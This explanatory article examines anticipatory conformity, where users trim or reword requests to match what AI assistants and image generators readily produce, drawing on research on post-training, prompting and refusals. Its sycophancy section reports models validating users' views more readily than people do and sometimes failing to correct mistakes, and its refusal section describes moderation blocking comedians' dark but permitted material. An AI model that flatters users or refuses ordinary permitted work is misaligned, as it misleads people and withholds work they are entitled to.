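# Anticipatory conformity: how users reshape their requests to fit what AI assistants readily produce

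## What anticipatory conformity means

Anticipatory conformity means that, before sending a request to an AI assistant, a user changes it, or the goal behind it, to fit what they expect the assistant to produce. The assistants are chatbots and writing tools built on large language models, which generate text from patterns in large amounts of writing. The change is easy to overlook because the user then asks for something ordinary and usually gets it.

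Suppose a woman has to speak at her father's funeral. He drove a bus, and for nineteen years he fought the town council over a hedge. She wants to tell his life through his complaint letters, jokes included, and to end without consolation. She has used an assistant at work and expects it to turn this material into a smooth tribute, with a warm opening and a last line about memory. The funeral is on Thursday, so she asks for a heartfelt eulogy for a retired bus driver who loved his garden. She gets a perfectly good one that doesn't mention the hedge.

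The case is hypothetical, but her expectation is plausible. Blashki (2026), in *Don't let AI give your eulogy*, describes a colleague's retirement speech that was beautifully written, well paced and "utterly lifeless". Other users expect something different. Buckley, a woman quoted in a Good Morning America report on ChatGPT vows and eulogies, gave the chatbot details about her stepson, picked the main points out of the speech it produced and put them in her own words. She said that "ChatGPT is only going to give you what you put into it". If she is right, the hedge needs to be in the request, because leaving it out makes the smooth version almost certain.

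In the eulogy case, the *goal* is the speech built on the letters, the *request* is the sentence the woman typed, and the *output* is the text that came back. To show that something was lost between the goal and the output, a researcher would need her *stated goal*. This is what she says she wants, with criteria for success, recorded before any contact with the assistant. The output's smoothness is an *assistant default*, meaning the content, form or stance a model produces when the user does not specify otherwise. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) use nearly the same notion in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* and add that a default should only be a starting point. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with animal products, but it should switch once it learns that the user is vegan.

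### Where defaults come from

Developers first train a base model to continue all kinds of text. They then post-train it, usually on example answers and then on ratings, which make the kinds of answer that raters prefer more likely. Both post-training steps narrow the range of answers the model produces.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the narrowing through Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release a copy after each training stage. They drew sixteen answers to every prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In a line of models whose examples came from only two other models, the example stage alone removed 62% of the base model's variety, averaged over fifteen tasks. Another line, with broader examples, had lost 38% after the same stage. On story prompts, the base model's sixteen attempts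 amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, and the fully trained models' to about 2.6. An AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. In one line, variety of wording on the story prompts rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A user who asks for a second draft of the eulogy may therefore get different wording with the same content.

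Ratings contribute because raters like familiar text. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) credits Zhang and colleagues with the argument that this steady preference drives much of the loss, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) calls it "typicality bias". Developers often replace human raters with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer, and this can exaggerate small quirks in the data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that a set of stylistic features correlated at +0.36 with reward models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's.

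Dierking and colleagues set out the arithmetic by which a slight preference becomes a near-certainty. In the standard method, training maximises reward and penalises departure from the base model, and the best possible solution gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the probability

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ grows as the tie to the base model weakens. Take two eulogies, one smooth and one odd, that the base model would write equally often, and let the smooth one score higher by 0.1. With $\beta = 10$ it becomes about 2.7 times as probable as the odd one. With $\beta = 50$ it becomes about 148 times as probable, though the raters' taste has not changed at all.

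Models can default to strangely specific details. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using five short prompts such as "Write a story". Just over half the stories included a lighthouse, and 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, among them "Elias", "Mara" and "clockmaker". "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels. The eleven words were much less common in the training data of Olmo 3, which are public. Only 3,053 of its 78,958 post-training stories contained any of them, though the share was higher in the material for the later, preference-based stages. Hamilton and Mimno suspect, but have not tested, that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content and towards whatever is safest.

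Dierking and colleagues distinguish "default collapse", where a model's unprompted answers concentrate on one perspective, from a loss of "steerability", where it no longer takes another perspective on instruction. A model can have a narrow default and still take other perspectives when asked. In their experiments, however, models trained towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism, soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, and with further training they also got worse at choosing the other side when explicitly told to. The training was deliberately one-sided, and the researchers do not claim that it represents commercial assistants. The woman with the eulogy is probably right about what the assistant does by default, but she can't know whether it could have written the speech about the hedge, because she did not ask.

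### Four changes a user can undergo

Suppose she had asked for the letters and told the assistant to quote them verbatim, list no virtues and stop at the last complaint. That would be *wording adaptation*, which changes how a request is phrased but not its goal. People do this all the time, and researchers have measured how much of the improvement in results comes from it.

She engaged in *request narrowing*, cutting the request down before sending it because she expected the assistant to handle the full version badly. Her goal may well be unchanged, and she may stand at the lectern on Thursday still wishing she were reading out the letter of March 2009.

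*Goal revision* is a change in what the user wants after she sees the assistant's output. She reads the smooth eulogy, finds it moving, and decides that this is what the family needs. The change could be a loss, or an improvement on a rather risky plan. An *attitude shift* is a broader change, in her opinions or values. She comes to think that jokes have no place at funerals, and would say so in a survey that didn't mention eulogies or assistants. A conventional eulogy written with an assistant isn't evidence that the writer holds conventional opinions, so researchers have to measure attitudes separately from the text.

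These changes also differ in timing. Users make anticipatory changes before sending a request, based on a prediction, and reactive changes in response to an output. A reactive change can become anticipatory. IBM's *Are you starting to sound like the chatbots you talk to?* (2026), a newsletter article used here only as an illustration, describes a customer whose problem is too odd for a service bot. After some arguing, the customer restates the request without the niceties and the backstory, which is a reactive change. If the same customer leaves out the backstory at the start of the next conversation, the change has become anticipatory, and the earlier failure that explains it does not appear in that conversation.

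Most experiments measure reactive conformity. The experimenter assigns a task, shows participants some output and records what they do next, so a request that somebody gives up before typing goes unrecorded. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) point out in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* that laboratory studies of language models tend to run structured sessions with instructed users, and reduce what those users bring to a coarse category such as novice or expert. They instead analyse the first message of each conversation in chat logs, on the ground that it reflects the user's own language and "original intentions". This is reasonable enough for a study of phrasing, which theirs mainly is, but it would not be for a study of goals, because the woman's first message would look like a sincere wish for a standard eulogy.

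A few experiments manipulate users' expectations beforehand. Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* reports on an older one, with a co-author at the M.I.T. Media Lab, in which researchers primed users before they talked to a chatbot. The same chatbot then responded differently depending on what the users assumed about it. This is evidence that expectations affect a conversation once it has begun, but it doesn't cover what people decided not to ask.

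### Zuboff's phrase

The phrase "anticipatory conformity" comes from writing about surveillance. Shoshana Zuboff's *Big other* (2015), an article on how internet companies profit from data about behaviour, refers back to a discussion of it in her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, a study of workplaces where computer systems had begun to record what employees did. Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, quotes the book's central observation that workers anticipated the observer's expectations so keenly that merely knowing they were visible was "enough to induce conformity". But some foremen manipulated the data, and some workers treated the monitoring as a dare.

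In Zuboff's 2015 article, anticipatory conformity requires a conscious choice to conform, made for "the purposes of evasion of sanctions and social camouflage". It also requires a difference, or at least a possible one, between what the person does and what they would otherwise have done.

The same difference appears with AI assistants, in this case between the speech about the hedge and the sentence the woman typed. But nobody will punish her for an odd request, and at most she loses a quarter of an hour and gets a bad draft. (Companies do store conversations, and a user who avoids a subject for that reason is conforming in Zuboff's original sense.) She is predicting what the software does well rather than what someone will approve of. Mistakes are less likely to be corrected when people conform for convenience than when they conform under surveillance. A worker who misjudges what the manager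 wants is likely to hear about it, but a user who wrongly believes that the assistant cannot write a strange eulogy, and so never asks for one, gets no correction.

Social psychology usually divides conformity into two kinds, normative and informational, which do not quite cover anticipatory conformity. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems at once, describes both. In the normative kind, people go along with a group to avoid social penalties, and in the informational kind, they do so because they think the others are more likely to be right. Zuboff's workers are close to the normative case. The woman would fit the informational one if she took the assistant's style as a guide to how eulogies ought to sound. But if she thinks her own idea is better and just not worth the trouble, neither description fits her.

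The conscious choice is the least certain part of the comparison. Zuboff herself expected it to fade. Workers could drop the required behaviour when they left the building, but she argued that when people cannot escape observation, anticipation becomes "a new kind of automaticity". Something similar could happen without any observer. After a year of asking for standard texts, a user might no longer think of the hedge before typing, and would truthfully tell an interviewer that they had held nothing back. Whether this happens is an empirical question, which researchers could settle only if users had stated their goals before the habit formed.

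No published study appears to apply Zuboff's phrase to AI assistants, but researchers have other terms for parts of the same idea. Zhu and colleagues use "molding" for the way a user's phrasing settles early, and "path dependence" for the way minor first choices reinforce themselves, as with the QWERTY keyboard. They also discuss "criteria drift", Shankar and colleagues' term for how people's standards of quality shift as they see a model's outputs. This is close to goal revision. Linguists call it "accommodation" when people adjust their speech or writing to the person they are addressing. None of these terms refers specifically to users cutting down a request before they send it.

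### Sycophancy, persuasion and skill

Sycophancy is the opposite process, in which the model adapts its answers to the user. MIT News distinguishes agreement sycophancy, in which a model is so agreeable that it may give wrong information or fail to tell users they are mistaken, from perspective sycophancy, in which it mirrors their values and political views. *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that 11 leading models tested on interpersonal dilemmas validated the user's side 49% more often than people did, on average.

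Both processes leave the user and the assistant in agreement, so agreement alone cannot show which of them adapted to the other. The same is true of similarity in style. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had sixteen models continue human dialogues and found that the models picked up the style of the preceding turn, often more strongly than the human speakers had. If a user's prompts and an assistant's replies grow alike over a month, the model may therefore have caused some of the likeness. Sycophancy can also hide anticipatory conformity. An assistant that readily approves of whatever the user asks for will approve of the request for a standard eulogy, and a test that compares the answer with the user's expressed wishes will not detect a problem, because the wishes changed before the test began.

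Anticipatory conformity differs from deliberate persuasion in that it can happen without anyone designing a message or system to lead the user to a particular view. It can happen even if nobody at the company that built the assistant has any opinion about hedges.

Ordinary skill is harder to distinguish from anticipatory conformity, because experienced users also write differently from beginners and avoid what a tool does badly. Skilled users reword a request to bring the output closer to their goal, whereas conforming users change what they ask for to fit the output they expect. Narrowing a request can also be skilful, which is one reason people disagree about whether anticipatory conformity is a failure. If the woman had written the speech about the letters herself and asked the assistant only for the order of service, she would have asked for less without losing anything she wanted.

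## How expectations narrow a request before it is sent

To narrow a request, a user has to guess what would happen to the full version. People make guesses like this with all software. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) describes someone writing an encyclopedia article on chocolate, who has in mind a long section heading about the ethical, environmental and socio-economic effects of cacao farming in various tropical regions. Before typing it, the writer pictures how it would look on the page and shortens it to "Ethical impacts of Cacao farming". The word processor would have accepted the long version, but the writer cut the environmental and socio-economic effects because of a prediction about how the heading would look.

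That prediction was reliable because the same keystrokes always produced the same heading. A language model accepts any request and may answer the same one differently each time, so its users have much less basis for predicting what it will produce.

### The gulf of envisioning

Software designers have long worked with two "gulfs". The gulf of execution lies between what a person intends and getting the computer to do it, and the gulf of evaluation lies between what the computer did and the person's understanding of it. Both apply once a person has a definite intention. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that with language models the hard part comes earlier, when the user must turn a goal into an intention definite enough to write down. They call this the gulf of envisioning, the distance between a user's first intentions and a prompt written with foresight of how the model's abilities could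 serve them. They divide it into three gaps, using the example of a retirement toast for a friend called Taylor.

The *capability gap* concerns what the task should be. Someone writing a toast alone can find out what it needs along the way, by trying a joke and cutting it, but someone who delegates it has to set out the procedure beforehand, often without having one and without knowing which parts the model can do. The *instruction gap* concerns wording. A user who knows what the toast should be like may still not know whether to ask for something "heartfelt", assign the model a role such as best friend, or paste in some notes about golf, and small changes of phrasing can alter the output considerably. The *intentionality gap* concerns what to expect back. A user who types only "Write a toast for Taylor" has skipped the planning and has nothing to judge the finished text against, so they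 will find it hard to say whether the model could do better, or how.

Any of the gaps can lead the woman from the eulogy example to leave out her hedge. She may be unable to picture a model handling it, or unable to find the words for a funeral speech that is funny and offers no comfort. If she never worked out what the speech should do, she will also have trouble noticing what the standard version lacks.

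Subramonyam and colleagues draw on cognitive psychology and an analysis of three existing interfaces rather than an experiment, so their framework explains how narrowing could happen but not how often it does. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a core challenge, and calls for interfaces that make models easier to guide and for models that understand their users better.

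### Old habits and early failures

Some expectations come from other tools. *Functional fixedness* is the tendency to see only an object's familiar use. In Karl Duncker's candle problem, people who receive a box of tacks struggle to see that the box could hold a candle, because they think of it as a container for tacks.

Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025), in *Trapped by Expectations*, looked for the same tendency among ChatGPT users. They asked 450 crowdworkers how often they used chatbots, search engines and voice assistants such as Alexa, and what they expected ChatGPT to be able to do. Each participant then used it for one of six decision tasks, such as ranking three diets. People who used search engines more tended to expect less of ChatGPT's summaries, and people who used voice assistants more tended to expect less of its tutorials and decision support. The correlations were all around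 0.1 in size, so earlier habits account for only about 1% of the variation in expectations.

The differences in what people typed were easier to see. Participants who searched the web daily wrote longer prompts than those who rarely did (a median of 60 characters against 23), stayed closer to the wording of the task and changed less from one prompt to the next. Liu and colleagues read this as search behaviour carried over into chat. They may be right, but their design can't separate the effect of searching from other traits of heavy searchers. They also found that participants wrote longer prompts with a more varied vocabulary after a disappointing answer. This suggests persistence, but participants couldn't easily give up, because everyone had an assigned task and had to submit at least four prompts.

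Users also form expectations from the assistant's earlier answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) describes this with a "human generalization function", in which a person sees how a model answers one question and forms a belief about whether it would answer another correctly. People then give the model the questions they think it can handle. A model can be better than its rival on every question and still make more errors in use, because its successes lead people to give it questions it gets wrong. Narrowing is the opposite mistake, where people withhold a question the model would have answered well.

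*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. They were randomly assigned to see it fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones, though the researchers had expected them to.

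The bids fell as participants saw more failures, and they were also low overall. Someone who took the demonstration as a forecast and cared only about average winnings would have bid up to 45 cents after seeing nine successes in ten, and up to 25 cents after seeing five. Participants who saw the nearly perfect performance bid the furthest below what it seemed to justify. They may have been careful with money, or doubted that their own prompts would work as well as the ones they had seen. The experiment gives good causal evidence that seeing a tool fail makes people less willing to try it. It doesn't show that people simplify their requests, because participants couldn't ask for a simpler diagram.

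### Writing for an AI and for a colleague

Having the same person delegate the same job twice shows the effect of expectations more directly. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* with 16 engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution, all experienced with AI agents. Each participant chose a project that would keep a new team member busy for months, such as a script-writing assistant or a major home renovation. They then had 20 minutes to write a brief for a human colleague and 20 minutes to write one for an AI, and the researchers balanced the order. The AI was to be "competent" and run on the best models of the time (Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5).

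The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words and those for the colleague 175, though lengths varied widely. Petridis and colleagues compare the briefs for the colleague to a compass, because they gave a direction and left the route open, and the briefs for the AI to railway tracks, because they fixed the route. All 16 participants prescribed the AI's outputs in detail. Many also listed the sources it should use or set points at which it had to stop and report. In interviews, they described the AI as a literal executor that would follow instructions exactly but miss their intent. One feared that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a sophisticated one that was hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would have guessed that he wanted something simple. Another participant required daily check-ins but also told the AI to "feel free to explore as broadly and widely as you see fit". No brief for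 a colleague included this permission, because participants assumed that a colleague already had that freedom.

Most of this is adaptation of wording, since the project stayed the same and participants said afterwards that both briefs captured its full scope. Yet the AI briefs, though twice as long, left out some of what participants wanted from a colleague. The human briefs contained open questions and invitations to disagree with the plan. Several participants said they would have liked an AI to push back in the same way, but they didn't expect it to, so they wrote checklists.

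Expectations also made some requests bigger, because people who think of a model as tireless will ask it for things they would not ask of a colleague. One participant wanted a daily scan of the research literature. Another set up pairs of AI agents to compete with each other, which she could do because "these agents are free and their time is free". The participants work for a company where few employees see the bill for computing.

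Nobody ran the briefs, so the study doesn't show whether the AI needed the tracks. Petridis and colleagues expect the need for step-by-step instructions to fade as models get better at inferring intent. But whether users will notice depends partly on how much effort it takes them to find out.

### What an unusual request costs

Even a user with accurate expectations can have good reason to ask for something ordinary. Mikeda (2026), in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, explains this through metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking. Mikeda argues that people who use AI routinely get better at predicting what a model will do, but often skip "intent formation", the work of settling goals, constraints and criteria before they start. Specifying an idiosyncratic goal takes effort, and a generic request returns fluent text without it. A user may therefore come to know what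 the assistant will produce better than she knows what she wants. Mikeda drew this framework from other people's studies and has not tested it.

Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, turned the same trade-off into a mathematical model. Each user has a taste $\theta$, and tastes in the population follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The user sends the AI a message $s$ about her taste, blurred by noise of variance $\sigma_U^2$. She can make the message more precise, but precision takes effort. The AI's best guess at what she wants is

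$$\hat\theta = w\,s + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_U^2}$$

A vague message gets a small weight $w$, so the output moves towards the average taste $\mu$, the assistant's default. The user chooses the precision that minimises her total loss, which is the expected squared gap between the output and her taste plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each unit of information she sends. She can also do the job herself for a fixed loss.

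In Castro and colleagues' model, users close to the average send no information and accept the default, users further out explain themselves, and the most unusual ones work alone. With the paper's illustrative values ($\sigma = 1$, $\lambda = 1$), users within about 0.87 standard deviations of the mean say nothing, which would be about 61% of users. That figure depends on the chosen values and is not an estimate of real behaviour. The users who end up furthest from what they wanted are those just inside this border, whose tastes aren't quite different enough from the average to be worth explaining.

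The woman with the hedge is surely well outside that border, so under the model, she would either explain the speech at length or write it herself. She does neither, partly because her deadline leaves her less time to explain. Castro and colleagues also assume that users know exactly what the AI will do with a message, whereas she has to guess how it will respond.

Some invented numbers show what a wrong guess can do. Say that a successful personal eulogy is worth 10 to her, that she gives the assistant a 40% chance of managing it, and that specifying it costs her 2 in effort. A standard eulogy is worth 6, succeeds 95% of the time and costs 0.5 to request. In expectation,

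$$\text{personal: } 0.4 \times 10 - 2 = 2 \qquad\qquad \text{standard: } 0.95 \times 6 - 0.5 = 5.2$$

and she is right, on her beliefs, to ask for the standard one. Now suppose that a new model would succeed with the personal eulogy 90% of the time. That request has become worth $0.9 \times 10 - 2 = 7$ and is the better choice. But she still believes in the 40%, so she keeps asking for standard texts, nearly always gets a good one, and never finds out.

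The calculation assumes she has only one attempt. If she could recognise a failed draft and still had time to ask for the standard version, trying the personal one first would be worth $0.4 \times 10 - 2 + 0.6 \times 5.2 = 5.12$, almost the same as the 5.2 from asking for the standard version straight away. With one attempt, she would have to put the chance of success above 72% for the personal request to be the better choice. With a second attempt available, about 42% would be enough. So when there is no deadline, a user gains very little by avoiding the unusual request. This assumes that a smooth first draft wouldn't change her mind about what she wants.

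Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this kind of trap the hot stove effect and offered it as an alternative explanation of why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change. People who overrate an option keep choosing it and discover their mistake, but those who underrate it avoid it and do not. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) extends the theory to people who try a disappointing option less often rather than abandoning it, and finds that the bias persists. Occasionally making an unusual request to an assistant would therefore reduce the error but not necessarily remove it. Experiments support the effect well in individual choices, but applying it to AI assistants is an inference. Unlike people who learn only from their own experience, users of assistants also hear about other people's successes.

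### Hiding the preferred answer

Users sometimes change a request because they expect the assistant to agree with them too readily. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum, covering the second half of 2025. By their estimate, which rests on counting characteristic words, about 8% of the discussion concerned custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy. Users told the model to challenge their reasoning, or adopted a cold, technical tone to discourage pleasantries. (Some of the advice, such as starting an instruction with "Be" instead of "You are", belongs to the general folklore of prompting.)

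One user recommended asking questions without hinting at the preferred answer. For example, someone who feels unwell after eating a banana and has read something about reactions might ask whether bananas are an allergen. According to this user, the model will focus on that worry and put them off bananas for good. The user suggested asking instead about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas in general, which brings a more balanced reply.

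Asking a neutral question is a sensible defence against flattery, and the user's motive is the opposite of conformity, because they want an independent judgement. But wording adaptation has become request narrowing, because the neutral question leaves out the illness that prompted it. A balanced account of bananas is of limited use to someone who may be allergic to them. "I felt ill after eating a banana; what could explain it?" would have kept the symptom without suggesting the answer.

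Noshin and colleagues describe other users in the forum who had stopped having personal conversations with chatbots and used them only for utility tasks. One no longer treated the AI as a companion or asked it for recommendations, because they distrusted its flattery. These are first-hand reports of requests that people no longer send, but they can't show how common this is, since the researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy. The change isn't obviously a loss, because a person who decides that a flattering machine is a bad confidant may be content with that decision.

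### Requests nobody sends

Researchers have mostly measured how much people dislike refusals, although refusals should offer the best chance to observe people abandoning a request, because the failure is explicit. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 participants 18 exchanges with an AI system that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less with fabricated ones and least with refusals, even though they rated the fabricated answers as less accurate than the correct ones. An explanation made a refusal more satisfying when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent.

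A user who would rather have a wrong answer than none has a motive to avoid whatever triggers a refusal. The experiment does not show that anyone does this, because the researchers supplied the questions and the participants had no requests of their own to drop. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users enter their own prompts, see answers from two models and choose the better one. Users were substantially less likely to choose an answer that refused on ethical grounds. The data show how users judged refusals, but do not include prompts they considered and decided not to send.

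Interviews come closer to showing this narrowing. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), comedians who had tried language models as writing tools complained that moderation kept them from their preferred material, some of it dark or potentially offensive. One explained that a comedian normally writes the unacceptable version first and then makes it acceptable, but that AI models start tidying "before you have a chance to explore". Such a writer might naturally bring only clean material to the assistant next time. However, the comedians were describing what happened to requests they had already made, and the models they used are now old.

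There is experimental evidence that failures make people less willing to try a tool, and some users say they have stopped asking for some things. No study cited here followed people from a stated goal to a request they decided not to send. Chat logs can show habits forming in the prompts people send, but not what they held back. If refusals in a company's logs fell by half in a year, the model might have become more permissive, or the people it kept refusing might have stopped asking.

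## How people learn to word requests for a model

A user who has decided what to ask for still has to word the request so that the software produces it. Rewording often improves the result, but it is not always clear from studies of prompting whether users changed only their wording or also what they were asking for.

### Talking to computers before chatbots

Early programs that accepted English could handle only a limited vocabulary, and their designers wanted users to keep to it without having to study it first. In *How to Get People to Say and Type What Computers Can Understand*, Zoltan-Ford (1991) had people type or speak to an inventory program that gave some users terse messages and others wordy ones. Users' inputs became more like the messages they received in length and vocabulary. Users also adopted more of the acceptable phrases when error messages repeated those phrases.

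People copy a computer's words partly because of what they believe about it. In *The Role of Beliefs in Lexical Alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011), participants took turns naming and matching pictures with a partner, supposedly either a person or a computer. When the partner used an unusual but acceptable name for an object, participants tended to use it too. They did so more when they thought the partner was a computer, and most when they thought it was a basic one, although the partner behaved the same way each time. They were adjusting to a limitation they expected but had not seen.

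Users' adjustments can make them harder for a system to understand. Oviatt, MacEachern and Levow (1998), in *Predicting Hyperarticulate Speech During Human-Computer Error Resolution*, found that when a speech system failed, users repeated themselves more slowly and clearly, with longer pauses. This helps a listener in a noisy room, but developers had trained the recognisers of the time on ordinary speech, so the repeated words could be harder to recognise.

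Some people also have to adapt much more than others. Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, tested five companies' recognisers on recorded interviews and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers, against 19% for white speakers. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) then asked Black Americans to keep diaries of their experiences with voice technology. Participants described changing the way they spoke to get better results, and the errors left them feeling that the technology wasn't made for them. A woman who changes her accent to set a timer still gets her timer, but speakers whom the recogniser handles well don't have to change how they speak. It is less clear whether typed prompts impose a similar burden, because research on prompting has mostly looked at prompts in English, often from people who work with technology.

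### Captions for pictures that don't exist yet

Much of the close observation of prompting is of people using image generators, which produce a picture from a typed description. In *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation*, Oppenlaender (2022) describes spending three months in late 2021 making pictures with VQGAN–CLIP, an early free system, while following and joining the people who posted such pictures on Twitter.

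Oppenlaender made 885 images and sorted the parts of people's prompts into six kinds. Subject terms name what should be in the picture, and style modifiers, such as "oil painting", describe how it should look. Quality boosters, such as "award-winning" or "trending on artstation" (ArtStation is a site where illustrators show their work), are meant to improve any picture. Users also supplied example images, repeated words for emphasis, as in "a very very very very very beautiful landscape", and added "magic terms" like "control the soul" in the hope of a surprising result.

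The phrases seem less strange given that developers trained the systems on pictures from the web and the text that accompanied them. Because of this training, an accurate description of a picture is often not enough to produce it. According to Oppenlaender, users have to imagine that the picture already exists on the web and predict how other people would have described it.

Users add quality boosters to improve an image's finish, but these can also change the rest of the picture. One of Oppenlaender's examples extends the prompt "ufo landing" with an early photographic process, the phrase "trending on /r/art" and the name of Greg Rutkowski, a contemporary illustrator. So many people used Rutkowski's name to get richer detail that it worked more as a quality booster than as a style, though trained viewers could still recognise his style in the images. Long strings of boosters could also make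 the subject harder to control. Users could correct some defaults directly. For example, VQGAN–CLIP tended to add heart-shaped objects when the prompt contained "love", and users could keep them out by giving "heart" a negative weight.

Oppenlaender could observe only people who chose to post their prompts, and some people kept theirs secret because they were selling the pictures. The posts also don't record what people hoped to make before they started.

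In *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) studied how users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, changed their prompts from one attempt to the next. They collected prompts from a public Midjourney channel between 23 January and 1 March 2023 and grouped them into 107,051 threads, each meant to contain one user's attempts at a single picture. Most threads were one or two prompts long. In the 645 threads with at least ten prompts, the prompts grew longer, stock phrases such as "8K" and "highly detailed" took up a larger share of them, and the wording became more predictable to a language model.

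Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that users may have noticed they had left out details, which would explain the added length, or picked up a style that Midjourney handled better, which would explain the stock phrases. They find evidence for both but do not say how much each contributed, and the effects are small. Prompts averaged 16.7 words when users asked to enlarge the resulting pictures, a rough sign of satisfaction, and 14.8 words when they did not. When two people repeatedly describe the same pictures to each other, they usually shorten their descriptions as they come to share names for things, but Midjourney could not learn from the exchange, so only the user adjusted.

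They also report that in threads where prompts started short and grew, the prompts ended up about as long as in threads where they started long and shrank. They suggest that users were converging on a range of lengths that works. Some of this would happen by chance, since a prompt that follows an unusually short one will probably be longer whatever the model does.

The study can't show much about users' goals because the researchers counted each new main subject as a new thread. A user who gave up on a dinosaur and asked for a cat would count as having two projects. Smaller changes stayed within a thread. In one thread, a user asks for a logo of a walking tiger, and by the fourth prompt the tiger is running and jumping with its mouth open, in gold and black. The user may have wanted that tiger all along or may have got the idea from the earlier pictures, and the prompts would look the same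 either way.

### Changing the picture as well as the prompt

Interviewers can ask people what they were trying to do. For *Is It AI or Is It Me?*, Mahdavi Goloujeh, Sullivan and Magerko (2024) interviewed 19 people who already used an image generator about how they wrote, judged and refined their prompts. The main barriers were getting the AI to match their intentions and learning how to write prompts. The study describes users who know what they want and struggle to get it, so it mostly documents changes in wording.

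Users also learn from each other. In *The Social Construction of Generative AI Prompts* (2024), also based on 19 interviews, the same researchers distinguish members of the Midjourney community who worked alone or kept their prompts to themselves from those who built on other people's prompts, collaborated or set out to provoke. They describe a fine line between taking inspiration from someone's prompt and keeping ownership of one's own work. A newcomer who starts from a successful prompt may take over its subject along with its wording. (People learning to paint copy pictures too, and nobody thinks that this commits them to haystacks for life.)

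*The Prompt Artists* has clearer cases of people changing the picture itself. Chang, Druga and colleagues (2023) surveyed 161 users of image models at an American technology company and interviewed 11 especially active ones. The models were roughly as capable as DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022. The researchers watched each interviewee make an image, then asked about that person's best and worst pieces.

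One of the artists, Dan Smith, made pictures of animals and discovered early on that the models often got paws and fingers wrong, so he frequently added "tall grass" to his prompts to hide the feet. This is a small example of anticipatory conformity. He probably lost little by it, because he still got the hybrid animals he wanted, and they looked better with their feet hidden.

Another artist, Ian Fischer, judged a picture partly by its prompt. He counted a photo of an owl turning into a croissant as a success because the prompt was so short, and a "bananasaurus rex" as a failure because he had to explain at length which parts were banana and which were dinosaur. Some of the artists regarded a concise prompt as part of the artwork, a kind of title. That is a legitimate aesthetic, but artists who hold it count the effort of specifying an unusual picture against the picture, so they have a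 reason to prefer ideas that the model can carry out from a few words.

Several of the artists worked hard to adapt their wording to the model so that they would not have to accept its usual output. Shai Noy wrote "intricate" instead of "detailed" because common words often gave uninspiring results, and Irina Blok read architecture blogs for vocabulary.

Paul Emmerich looked for the image model's mistakes. He found that it couldn't render an infinite mirror properly and that it sometimes put a cat's face on the back of a cat, and he turned both failures into styles. The pictures look little like typical cat photos, but he got the idea for them from the model's behaviour. If he hadn't meant to make two-faced cats before he saw one, this is goal revision, even though it took him away from the model's default output. Artists who use image models often think of them as a medium with its own texture,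 and some object when developers remove the glitches.

Most people have less reason than these unusually committed artists to consult an architecture blog. *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (2024), an analysis of prompts for image generators, found that the prompts dealt largely with surface appearance and popular, conventional imagery, and that colouring books, fantasy art and Christmas cards were common subjects. Image generators may have encouraged this taste for conventional images, but people already had it when they bought Christmas cards long before these tools existed.

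The three studies that observed or interviewed users most closely used models from 2021 to early 2023. Newer image generators draw hands and paws much more reliably and follow longer descriptions. They also let users ask for corrections in ordinary language, so there is less need for tall grass or Rutkowski's name. None of the researchers went back to ask whether people who learned these tricks had dropped them.

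### Chatbots and spreadsheets

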